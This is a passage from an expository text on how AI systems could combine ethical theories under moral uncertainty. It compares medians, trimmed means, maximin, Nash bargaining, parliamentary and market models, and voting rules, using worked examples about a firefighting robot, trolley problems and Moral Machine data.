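If k is 0.1, the rule removes A from the left door's total because A gives that door its highest score. It keeps A in the right door's total because B gives that door its highest score and has too much credence to remove. The totals are 11.1 for left and 15.2 for right, so the rule picks the right door. Dividing the left total by the remaining credence of 0.9 raises it only to 12.3. The rule could avoid this by removing exactly a tenth of the credence from each end, even if it had to remove only part of a theory.

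Szabo and colleagues' other proposal, the highest median, ranks actions by their median score. Theories that score an action below its median have at most half the credence, as do theories that score it above. The robot's medians are −1 for left and −2 for right, so it goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is not fanatical for any credence below one half.

The drawback is that a theory with more than half the credence always determines the choice by itself, however much is at stake according to the others. Szabo and colleagues admit that this drawback may seem serious, and suggest that the best compromise is probably a trimmed rule with a moderate k.

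The proof that the median is not fanatical guarantees less than it may seem to. Under the definition used, a rule is fanatical only if a low-credence theory could take over from every possible starting set of theories. The proof therefore needs only one starting set where this cannot happen, and it uses a single theory with all the credence. When no theory has a majority, a theory with 1% credence can still take over.

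| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory A (credence 0.495)** | −10 | −20 |
| **Theory B (credence 0.495)** | 20 | 10 |
| **Theory C (credence 0.01)** | 0 | 5 |

C has the middle score for both doors, so the medians are 0 for left and 5 for right. Right therefore wins, although left is better according to theories with 99% of the credence. Szabo and colleagues defend their demanding definition by noting that a low-credence theory may reasonably break a tie, but this case has no tie, and MEC would choose left.

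MEC needs only the gaps between scores to be comparable across theories, but the median and the trimmed mean also need the levels to be comparable. For example, lowering both of B's scores by 30 doesn't change the strength of B's preference between the doors or MEC's choice, but it changes the medians to −10 and −20, so left wins. Szabo and colleagues assume that the levels are comparable. A designer who doubts that the gaps are comparable has even less reason to trust the median or the trimmed mean.

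### Averting the worst case

Trimming reduces the influence of extreme scores, while a risk-averse rule gives the worst scores more influence. The simplest such rule is maximin, which ranks each action by the lowest score that any theory gives it. The robot goes right, because −1,000 is better than −10,000. Maximin does not use credences, and Szabo and colleagues prove that it is as vulnerable to fanaticism as MEC.

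*Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2026) adapts a financial measure of average losses in the worst cases. It first merges consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics into one ethics score, with fixed weights such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. It then adds a penalty based on the lowest-scoring cases when training a model to decide university or loan applications. The penalty targets bad cases in the data and does not address the risk that a particular theory is correct, so the method is not an alternative to MEC.

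The published penalty formula depends on the ethics scores and a threshold but not on the model's decisions, so it could not by itself steer the model toward better decisions. Aijaz and colleagues report standard measures such as accuracy, which do not show whether the decisions became more ethical.

One could apply the same financial measure to theories by averaging each action's scores over the worst 10% of credence. Deontology would then have a weight of a tenth instead of a hundredth. The scores would be about −1,001 for left and −102 for right, giving deontology more influence over the robot's choice. MacAskill and colleagues are open to a risk-averse version of MEC, but only if risk aversion is also the right response to ordinary uncertainty.

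### Weights that change with the action

All the rules so far start with one credence for each theory. Szabo and Modgil argue in *Accounting for Context* (2025) that a theory's weight should also depend on how well it can be used to judge a particular action in a particular situation.

In one example, a small robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, which could save many people if the blockade lasts. The right room contains an unconscious patient. The utilitarian case for going left depends on the robot predicting, with little time, whether the blockade will last, while the duty to save the patient doesn't depend on that prediction.

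Szabo and Modgil give each theory a reliability score between 0 and 1 for each action. One of their formulas multiplies each theory's credence by its reliability for the action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, and their reliabilities for the left room are 0.1 and 1. The products are 0.06 and 0.4, so the weights for that room are about 0.13 and 0.87. If both theories are fully reliable for the right room, their weights there stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

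This method can overturn a unanimous preference. Szabo and Modgil replace deontology with two-level utilitarianism, which follows moral rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. This theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule about insulin. Its reliability is therefore 1 for the right room and 0.1 for the left, while act utilitarianism's is 0.1 for both.

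| | Left: score | Left: weight | Right: score | Right: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act utilitarianism** | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| **Two-level utilitarianism** | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| **Weighted total** | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories favour the left room, but the right room has the higher total. Szabo and Modgil prove that even if every theory ranks one action below another, some set of reliabilities will reverse the order, provided that one theory's score for the worse action is higher than another theory's score for the better one. The example meets this condition because two-level utilitarianism gives the right room 3 and act utilitarianism gives the left room only 1.

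Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within subgroups reverses when the subgroups are combined. The University of California, Berkeley, found that it admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, although women had the higher admission rate in four of its six largest departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. In the analogy, the theories correspond to the departments and the two rooms to men and women. They conclude that the violation is not a real problem and that it shows the limits of rules that ignore context.

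The analogy explains how the reversal happens, but it does not justify acting on the totals. Berkeley's overall rates are comparable because each is a share of real applicants. The robot's totals are not comparable, because they give act utilitarianism a weight of 0.6 for one room and 0.13 for the other. Neither the probability that a theory is correct nor the share of people who accept it can depend on which room the robot is considering. Berkeley's overall rates were also a poor guide to whether its departments favoured men, and the departmental rates were more informative. By the same reasoning, the robot should look at the individual theories, both of which favour left.

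The result also depends on where each theory places its zero. Lowering both of two-level utilitarianism's scores by 3 keeps its preference for the left room just as strong, but the totals become 1 for left and 0 for right, so left wins. If both rooms had the same weights, left would win by 1 regardless of the weights or zeros. Szabo and Modgil could reply that their framework assumes a common zero, which rules out such a change. They would then have to explain why a score of 3 from one theory is really higher than a score of 1 from the other, and the example gives no reason to think so.

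The formula also does not make the robot more cautious about its poor forecast. Both theories have a reliability of 0.1 for the left room, so rescaling restores their original weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the room's total is the same as if the forecast were perfect. The right room has the higher total only because more of its weight goes to the theory with the higher scores.

Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to use this formula, and their concern is reasonable, since a robot should not risk a patient's life on a bad forecast. But the robot can account for the forecast's unreliability within each theory's scores. Suppose the forecast has a 10% chance of being right, and saving the insulin is worth nothing if it is wrong. Two-level utilitarianism's score for the left room then falls from 4 to 0.4, below its score of 3 for the right room. The theories no longer agree, and with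 the original credences the totals are 0.22 for left and 1.2 for right, so the robot saves the patient without overruling a unanimous preference. Engineers can check the 10% estimate against the robot's past forecasts.

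## Bargaining between ethical theories

Some philosophers want to combine ethical theories by imagining that the theories negotiate, much as a buyer and a seller can agree on a price without first working out whose satisfaction counts for more. This would avoid a central difficulty of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which needs a shared unit for every theory's scores.

### A parliament of theories

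In *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes that a person unsure which ethical theory is right imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain with each other for support on different issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves but might donate part of their income, because the utilitarian delegates would give up influence on other issues to win on those they consider most important.

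Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, although the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply this to a diner called Kira, who would most enjoy pork pie, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that counts only human welfare, 0.3 in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that counts all three, and 0.2 in a rule against eating pork. Under the theory she finds most credible, she should choose the pie, while the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably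 choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But half the delegates consider the linguine permissible, and Newberry and Ord reach their answer by judging which deals seem plausible, whereas an engineer would need a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set the voting aside and use a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the option a that maximises

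(v₁(a) − v₁(d))^c₁ × (v₂(a) − v₂(d))^c₂ × … × (vₙ(a) − vₙ(d))^cₙ,

where vᵢ(a) is theory i's score for the option and cᵢ is the theory's credence. The disagreement point, d, is what each party receives if no agreement is reached, so each bracket is one theory's gain from the agreement. Options that leave any theory worse off than at d are not eligible.

Multiplying the gains favours even divisions, as it did with Nash welfare in the game of Chicken. Splitting a theory into two identical versions also doesn't change the formula's answer, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. The same split can change the answer given by "my favourite theory".

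When two people cannot agree on a price, they keep what they have, but ethical theories have no equivalent default if bargaining fails. In her talk *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves uses a random choice as the default. The agent picks each theory with probability equal to its credence in that theory, then does what the chosen theory ranks highest.

Suppose there are three possible acts.

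| | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | MEC total | MEC total if Theory 2's scores are 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 4 | 400 |
| **C** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 284.2 |

A random choice leads to A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so the disagreement point is worth 6 to Theory 1 and 4 to Theory 2. Unlike A and B, C is acceptable to both theories, with gains of 1 and 3, so the agent chooses C if it must choose a single act.

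Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow lotteries between acts. C gives Theory 2 the larger gain although Theory 1 has more credence, and adding a small chance of A raises Theory 1's gain. If the agent does C with probability p and otherwise does A, Theory 1 gains 4 − 3p and Theory 2 gains 7p − 4. The product (4 − 3p)^0.6 × (7p − 4)^0.4 is highest when p = 18.4/21, so the bargain is to do C with a probability of about 0.88 and A with a probability of about 0.12.

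Multiplying all of Theory 2's scores by 100 switches MEC's choice from C to B. The bargain stays the same, because the change multiplies every option's Nash product by the same amount, 100^0.4. If the credences are shares of a population, a theory's supporters therefore gain nothing by scaling up all their scores, but they can still gain by misreporting one of them. If Theory 2's supporters claim that C is worth only 5 to them, the bargain settles on C for certain, which is really worth 7 to them. Honest reporting would have given them about 6.1.

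### What happens without a compromise

The firefighting robot has no act like C. It can go left, as utilitarianism recommends, or right, as deontology recommends, and any change in the probabilities that is better according to one theory is worse according to the other. With only two such options, the bargain is always the random choice itself. At credences of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology, the robot goes left with a probability of 99%, no matter how terrible it is, according to deontology, to abandon the collapsed person.

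This limits fanaticism, but it also ignores stakes that many people would want to respect. Greaves considers someone with a credence of 0.9 that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 0.1 that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably recommend not eating meat, whereas the bargain is to eat it with a probability of 90%.

The formula cannot rank the options if one theory gives them all the same score. That theory's gain is always zero, so every product is zero, even if the theory's credence is tiny. Greaves lists this as an open problem. A designer could exclude such theories, but would need a reason other than the formula's inability to handle them.

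### Choosing the disagreement point

Besides the random choice, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each theory its lowest available score or using a fixed default, such as doing nothing. In the three-act example, each option produces a different bargain.

| Disagreement point | Theory 1's score | Theory 2's score | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of theory | 6 | 4 | C 88%, A 12% |
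| Each theory's lowest score | 0 | 0 | C for certain |
| Doing nothing, if it scores 0 and 6 | 0 | 6 | C 80%, B 20% |

In the last row, Theory 2 does better than its credence would suggest because it has little to lose if the talks fail. Fanaticism can return in the same way. Suppose that in the robot's case a failure to agree would score −200 for utilitarianism and −10,000 for deontology, which is also deontology's score for going left. Compared with no agreement, utilitarianism then gains 199 points if the robot goes left and 198 if it goes right, while deontology gains nothing unless the robot has some chance of going right. The bargain therefore sends the robot right for certain, although deontology has a credence of only 0.01.

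Adding a useless option can also change the result. Letting the robot stay in the hallway, for example, reversed the verdict of MEC with variance normalisation. The random choice avoids this problem because no theory ranks the hallway first. A disagreement point built from each theory's lowest score avoids it only if options that every theory ranks below some alternative are excluded. Normalised MEC can also exclude those options, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider bargaining and normalised MEC roughly equal on this point.

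### One decision or several

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The four combinations score as follows under each theory.

| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
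|---|---|---|
| **Kill one, fund extinction work** | 10 | −10 |
| **Let two die, fund extinction work** | 9 | 9 |
| **Kill one, help the homeless** | −9 | −9 |
| **Let two die, help the homeless** | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over everything at once, utilitarianism concedes on the killing, which matters little under that theory, and common-sense morality concedes on the money. Jenny lets the two die and funds the extinction work, a combination that scores 9 under both theories.

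If the two theories bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to trade. Jenny flips a coin for each choice, and the average score is 0 on both theories. She has a one in four chance of both killing someone and helping the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories. Separate bargains can therefore produce a plan that scores worse on every theory than another available plan.

MEC reaches the better combination either way if the scores share a fixed unit. Letting the two die wins by an average of 9 points, and so does the extinction work. Normalising each choice separately would make its stakes equal for both theories, so MEC would lose this advantage and be left with two ties.

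Bargaining over everything at once would mean planning a whole life in advance. Newberry and Ord face the same problem with their parliament and suggest using common sense to decide which decisions to group together. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, suggests that theories make deals over time. For example, a theory that condemns eating meat might decide what to have for dinner in return for more charity work later, which matters more to utilitarianism. For a machine, someone would have to record which theories are owed concessions, and a robot that faces only one fire would have no later decision in which to make them.

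### Lotteries

Many people object to leaving a serious moral choice to chance. Even the three-act bargain leaves a 12% chance of choosing A, the worst act according to Theory 2.

Lotteries also weaken an apparent advantage of bargaining. Donors often want to divide their money when they are unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more. If each extra dollar does the same amount of good, MEC recommends giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie exactly. The Nash formula recommends dividing the money in proportion to the donor's credences. But it rates a lottery for the entire budget just as highly if the probabilities match those proportions, because each theory's expected score is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that donors who want to divide their money would be equally happy with the lottery.

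Designers could do as Bostrom does and have the robot take whichever act the bargain makes most probable. In the three-act example, it would always do C. With two theories and only two options, however, it would always follow the theory with more credence, as it would under "my favourite theory".

The 2019 draft of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. The published version (2024) finds that bargaining does much of what its supporters hoped, but that MEC with suitably normalised scores does too, and it leaves open which is better. The three-act example shows how close the two approaches can be. Variance normalisation undoes the multiplication by 100, so normalised MEC chooses C both before and after the multiplication, without a lottery.

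### A marketplace of theories

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, *Ergo*, 2025) defends bargaining with a different disagreement point. It uses a market as its model instead of a parliament. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to its credence, and if the theories make no deal, the agent spends each share as the theory that owns it recommends. Because the credences already determine the shares, the formula multiplies the gains without using credences as exponents.

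Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory that reverses this. If the theories share a unit, a dollar for deworming is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under MEC and a dollar for soup kitchens is worth 2.6, so all the money goes to deworming. In the market, the theories have nothing to trade, so Jane divides her money 60 to 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this the intuitive answer, and note that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy similarly divides its funds among "worldviews".

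The market produces a different result when the theories favour charities that undo each other's work. In the second case, Jane has equal credence in two theories, one favouring a fertility charity and the other a contraception charity. Spending the whole budget on either charity scores 10 for the theory that favours it and −10 for the other. Splitting the budget evenly scores 0 for both, because the effects cancel out. Spending it all on a malaria charity scores 3 for both, so the bargain gives that charity the whole budget.

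With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the first theory could score 4 by refusing to deal, so it would reject giving everything to malaria. But the formula still gives a bargain, with about 34% going to fertility and 66% to malaria. The first theory then scores about 5.4 and the second about −1.4, so both do better than the 4 and −4 they would score without a deal.

The market also limits how much an uncertain person has to give up. Someone with a small credence in the view that people should give away most of their money may spend the money not allotted to that view as their other theories permit, whereas under MEC the demanding view can determine the whole decision.

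These attractive results depend on having something to divide, and a robot that must go through one of two doors can't divide itself between them. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket, which brings back the random choice. They offer two versions, one that follows the lottery and one that takes the most probable act, and don't choose between them. If an agent has 10% credence that it should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, one of the three researchers finds a 10% chance of pushing him plausible, while another finds it wildly unattractive.

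Their answer to Jenny's problem is that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider both her choices together, so she should. This rule is sensible for people, but it makes a machine's ethics depend on its ability to plan. Two robots with the same theories and credences could act differently because one can compare longer plans.

### Which compromises people prefer

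Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgments fit sums or Nash products. They asked US adults to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each helping three equally large groups by different amounts. Depending on the scenario, the benefit was a shorter wait, a shorter journey, a cheaper visit or a longer life. Participants chose which of the three proposals was the "best compromise".

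In one scenario, three proposals would each cut the cost of a visit for three groups. The first saves one group $51 and the other two $1 each, the second saves one group $1 and the other two $101 each, and the third saves every group $51. The savings add up to $53, $203 and $153, so a utilitarian picks the second proposal. The products of the savings are 51, 10,201 and 132,651, so the Nash rule selects the third.

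Moore and colleagues asked participants about scenarios where the two rules conflict, collecting 216 answers in each of four conditions. Some participants saw only numbers, while others also saw a bar chart whose areas matched the sums, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes matched the products, or both.

| | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Numbers only** | 54% | 17% |
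| **With charts (range over three conditions)** | 67–76% | 11–18% |

A large majority of participants favoured the product even when they saw the chart designed to display sums. The result with numbers alone is less convincing, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of the participants without charts chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

The preference may also have more to do with equality than with bargaining, since the Nash rule often picks the more equal proposal. Moore and colleagues compared it with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and participants favoured the Nash rule wherever the two disagreed. At two settings of the penalty, however, the rules never disagreed, so the experiment could not distinguish between them there. Asking participants for the best "compromise" may also have encouraged even divisions. The proposals did not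 include lotteries, which are the part of the bargaining approach that people are most likely to reject.

They gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. GPT-4, a 2023 model, favoured the Nash rule over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when both rules agreed in these scenarios, it chose the answer they shared more often than chance only if the prompt described the Nash calculation. In scenarios with more varied numbers, it did so under every prompt. Older and smaller models followed the rules less closely.

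The choice between the rules would change few verdicts in existing data about moral decisions. Moore and colleagues found that the rules gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists and weighs the values for and against an action, and in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101, the verdicts differed 17% of the time.

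## Voting on moral questions

The Nash bargaining solution works without a shared unit, but each theory's scores must still show how much better one option is than another. Some theories may only rank the options. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of Kant, for whom murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. It makes little sense to ask whether the difference between murder and lying is larger than the difference between lying and failing to help. Voting needs only rankings, so it can include such a theory.

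### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three theories with equal credence rank three actions as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theory 1** | A | B | C |
| **Theory 2** | B | C | A |
| **Theory 3** | C | A | B |

Theories 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. In the same way, B beats C and C beats A, which creates a majority cycle. Whichever action a machine chooses, two of the three theories prefer the same other action. If the machine compares the actions in pairs and keeps the winner each time, the order of the comparisons determines the result. Starting with A against B leads to C, while starting with B against C leads to A.

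The Borda count avoids cycles by scoring each option by how many others it beats in each voter's ranking. Here every action gets 2 points from one theory, 1 from another and 0 from the third, so all three tie. If the credences are instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, weighting each theory's points by its credence gives A 1.0, B 0.9 and C 1.1, so C wins. But if A becomes unavailable, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, so the result depends on an option that loses.

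Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, applies to rules that combine a finite number of voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking. It shows that only a dictatorship, in which one voter's strict preferences always prevail, can meet four conditions. The rule must accept every possible set of rankings and never return a cycle. It must rank one option above another whenever every voter does (the weak Pareto principle), and its ranking of any two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Pairwise majority voting can return cycles, and the Borda count violates independence. "My favourite theory" meets every condition, but it makes the theory with the most credence a dictator.

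There are several ways to avoid the theorem's result. With only two options, such as the firefighting robot's two doors, majority voting meets all the conditions without a dictator. Majority voting also avoids cycles if the voters' rankings follow a common pattern, for example if everyone places the options on the same line from cautious to permissive and prefers those closer to their own ideal. The theorem doesn't apply to MEC because MEC uses comparable scores as well as rankings. Designers can also choose to give up the independence condition.

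### Ethical theories as voters

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes the credence-weighted Borda count for theories that provide only rankings. *Moral Uncertainty* defends it with the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today.

| | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarianism** | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
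| **Common-sense morality** | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
| **Deontology** | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

Julia should convict an innocent man under "My favourite theory", although theories that together have 65% of her credence rank conviction last. The Borda count favours a retrial, with 1.34 points against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction. Every theory ranks a retrial first or second.

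A retrial also beats each alternative head to head, and many voting theorists prefer rules that select such a winner whenever one exists. MacAskill and colleagues reject these rules because greater confidence in a theory can make the result worse according to that theory. In their example, a military commander has to get aid through enemy territory and divides her credence among five theories. One such rule picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, which is initially to arm her soldiers heavily. When her credence in the strictest theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the rule switches to bombing an ammunition factory, which that theory ranks lower. Under the Borda count, the same increase changes the choice from bombing a hospital, the strictest theory's last choice, to arming the soldiers heavily, its second choice.

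The Borda count has its own weakness, because its result can change when one option is split into two. Suppose Sophie can do nothing while a runaway train kills five workers, flip a switch so that it kills one, or push a large man in front of it. She has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first and doing nothing last. She also has a credence of 0.3 in each of two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. One of them ranks the switch above pushing the man, and the other ranks them equally. To deal with ties, MacAskill and colleagues score each option under a theory by subtracting the number of options ranked above it from the number ranked below it. They then weight these scores by Sophie's credence in each theory and add them up. The switch scores 0.5 and doing nothing scores 0.4. But if Sophie can flip the switch either left or right, with the same effect,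 doing nothing scores 0.6 and each way of flipping the switch still scores 0.5, so the Borda count now favors letting the five die.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by assigning each option a size, so that the two ways of flipping the switch split the original option's size between them. This restores the first result, but someone then has to decide which options are versions of the same one.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that the Borda count treats rankings as if they contained information about strength, and proposes a rule based on head-to-head defeats instead. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that "my favourite theory", which he had earlier defended, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory, and that the Borda count can too.

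Voting on proposals separately can make every theory worse off. For example, three equally credible theories might vote on three proposals, each worth 1 to two of the theories and −10 to the third, which is a different theory each time. With only two options, pass or reject, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote, so all three proposals pass and every theory gets −8. Rejecting all three would have given every theory 0.

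### Agents that hold a vote before acting

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tests two voting schemes in simulated agents. In one, Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with a limited voting budget, which it uses to vote for or against each action. Each theory's votes are weighted by its credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium among the programs, so the scheme is different from Nash bargaining.

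The agents moved around small grids that represented trolley problems. In the simplest, a trolley heads toward X people and the agent can divert it toward one bystander. Under utilitarianism, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, only harm that the agent causes counts, so diverting the trolley still scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0.

Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won in a single trolley problem regardless of how many people were on the track, because the programs voting for the two theories always used all their votes. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

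The other scheme, variance voting, prevents the programs from voting tactically. It is a form of variance normalisation that equalises the theories' average spreads over all the situations the agent meets, rather than their spreads in each decision. Suppose X is 2 half the time and 20 the other half, and the theories have equal credence. Deontology's normalised preference for doing nothing is always 2. Utilitarianism's normalised preference for diverting the trolley is 0.15 when X is 2 and 2.82 when X is 20, so the agent diverts it only when X is 20. Normalising variance separately within each choice between two actions could not distinguish these cases.

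Ecoffet and Lehman also gave the agent a third option, as in Sophie's case.

| | Push the large man | Switch (kills 2) | Do nothing (kills X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarianism** | −1 | −2 | −X |
| **Deontology** | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The switch is a natural compromise, but apart from minor glitches, agents using Nash voting never chose it. They chose the option favoured by whichever theory had slightly more credence. Agents using variance voting chose the switch when the credences were fairly close.

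Variance voting did worse when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that utilitarianism scores −300 and deontology −10. No agent chose doomsday, but adding the option made agents do nothing in many cases where they would otherwise have diverted the trolley. In the example with X at 2 or 20, doomsday increases utilitarianism's spread so much that its preference for saving the 20 falls from 2.82 to 0.14, while deontology's opposing preference falls only from 2 to 0.22, so the agent lets the 20 people die. Nash voting did not have this problem, but its training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman do not recommend one scheme over the other, and suggest that the better choice depends on the theories and the setting.

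### Learning how people would vote

Voting can also combine people's views without anyone having to write down an ethical theory. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system from about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars with failed brakes. Visitors see two possible accidents, such as one that kills three passengers and one that kills a pedestrian who is crossing illegally, and choose which the car should cause.

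The system describes each accident by 23 features, including the numbers of men, women, doctors and dogs, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It then estimates a set of weights, β, for each voter. The modelled probability that the voter chooses accident x over accident z is

Φ(β · (x − z)),

where β · (x − z) multiplies each difference between the accidents by the voter's weight for that feature and adds up the results. The function Φ converts this total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 1 gives 84%.

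Running 1.3 million models, one for each voter, would take a car too long in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the models' weights in advance. The car then uses the average weights to score each possible accident and chooses the one with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues choose the option that scores highest in their averaged model without holding a vote, and they prove that a vote would not change the result. The model implies a distribution of rankings, which they treat as an electorate. For that electorate, the highest-scoring option is always a winner under the Borda count and every other rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The choice among these rules therefore does not matter, and majority cycles cannot occur. However, this is because the averaging has already settled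 the disagreements between the real voters.

Averaging also gives more influence to people whose choices are more consistent. Suppose two accidents differ in one feature. One voter has a weight of 3 for that feature and chooses the first accident 99.9% of the time. Two others each have a weight of −1 and choose the second 84% of the time. The average weight is 1/3, so the car causes the first accident, although two of the three voters usually prefer the second. Large weights have the same effect as large scores under MEC.

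Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of test cases with two possible accidents and 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that the averaged model accurately approximates the Borda count, but not that the individual models represent the voters well. In simulations, the system found the right winner 84% of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92% with 100, but Moral Machine visitors made only 14 choices on average.

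### Who votes, and on what

Seth Baum argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that society has no single moral view for an AI system to discover. Designers first have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision can change what the system does.

The voters in the Moral Machine were people who happened to visit a website. Some of the same researchers later worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters in that project were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them made up to 100 choices, and models of their preferences predicted their choices about 90% of the time. Informed voters gave better data, but the charity still had to decide who had a stake in its work.

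Before anyone votes, designers choose which features voters can consider. The Moral Machine leaves out race and ethnicity. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) describes this omission as an ethical choice in itself. If the website had included them, the average weights might have given the car a racial preference. The designers kept voters from deciding this question because they did not trust the result.

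People also change their answers. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues asked the same participants the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Each question was about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average.

Random changes like these do less damage to a vote than to a model of one person. If 55% of people favour one patient and everyone has a 14% chance of giving the opposite answer, the expected vote for that patient is still 53.6%. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly expect much of the effect of careless answers to cancel out. But a person's model may still be wrong about that person, and the result of a close vote could change from one week to the next.

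Language models would be a poor substitute for unreliable human voters. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), 17% of people's answers across 14 choices between patients went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight language models listed alongside them. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option, so an electorate of such models would appear far more united than the public is.

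### When the majority is wrong

Even a perfect measure of public opinion would not show that the public is right. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that, according to one of its creators, the Moral Machine was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Several of its creators then used the data to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions "credible" but, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* notes, do not directly equate "credible" with "ethical".

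One defence of voting is that a group can be wiser than its members. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that individual moral mistakes may cancel out when a system combines many people's views. This can happen when people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, for example, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

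Noothigattu and colleagues also limit the vote to dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle. The law can therefore protect people from the majority, but only through rights it already recognises.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises the related worry that a majority can dominate a minority. Averaging voters' weights gives a minority some influence, but that influence can be less than its share of the population. Suppose 70% of voters care only about how many people survive and 30% care only about sparing pedestrians who obey the law, with weights of equal size. When the two concerns conflict, the average model sides with the minority only if the legal difference is more than 7/3 as large as the difference in lives. If the two differences are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the minority prevails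 in 3/14 of the conflicts, or about 21%, compared with its 30% share of voters.

### Drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable

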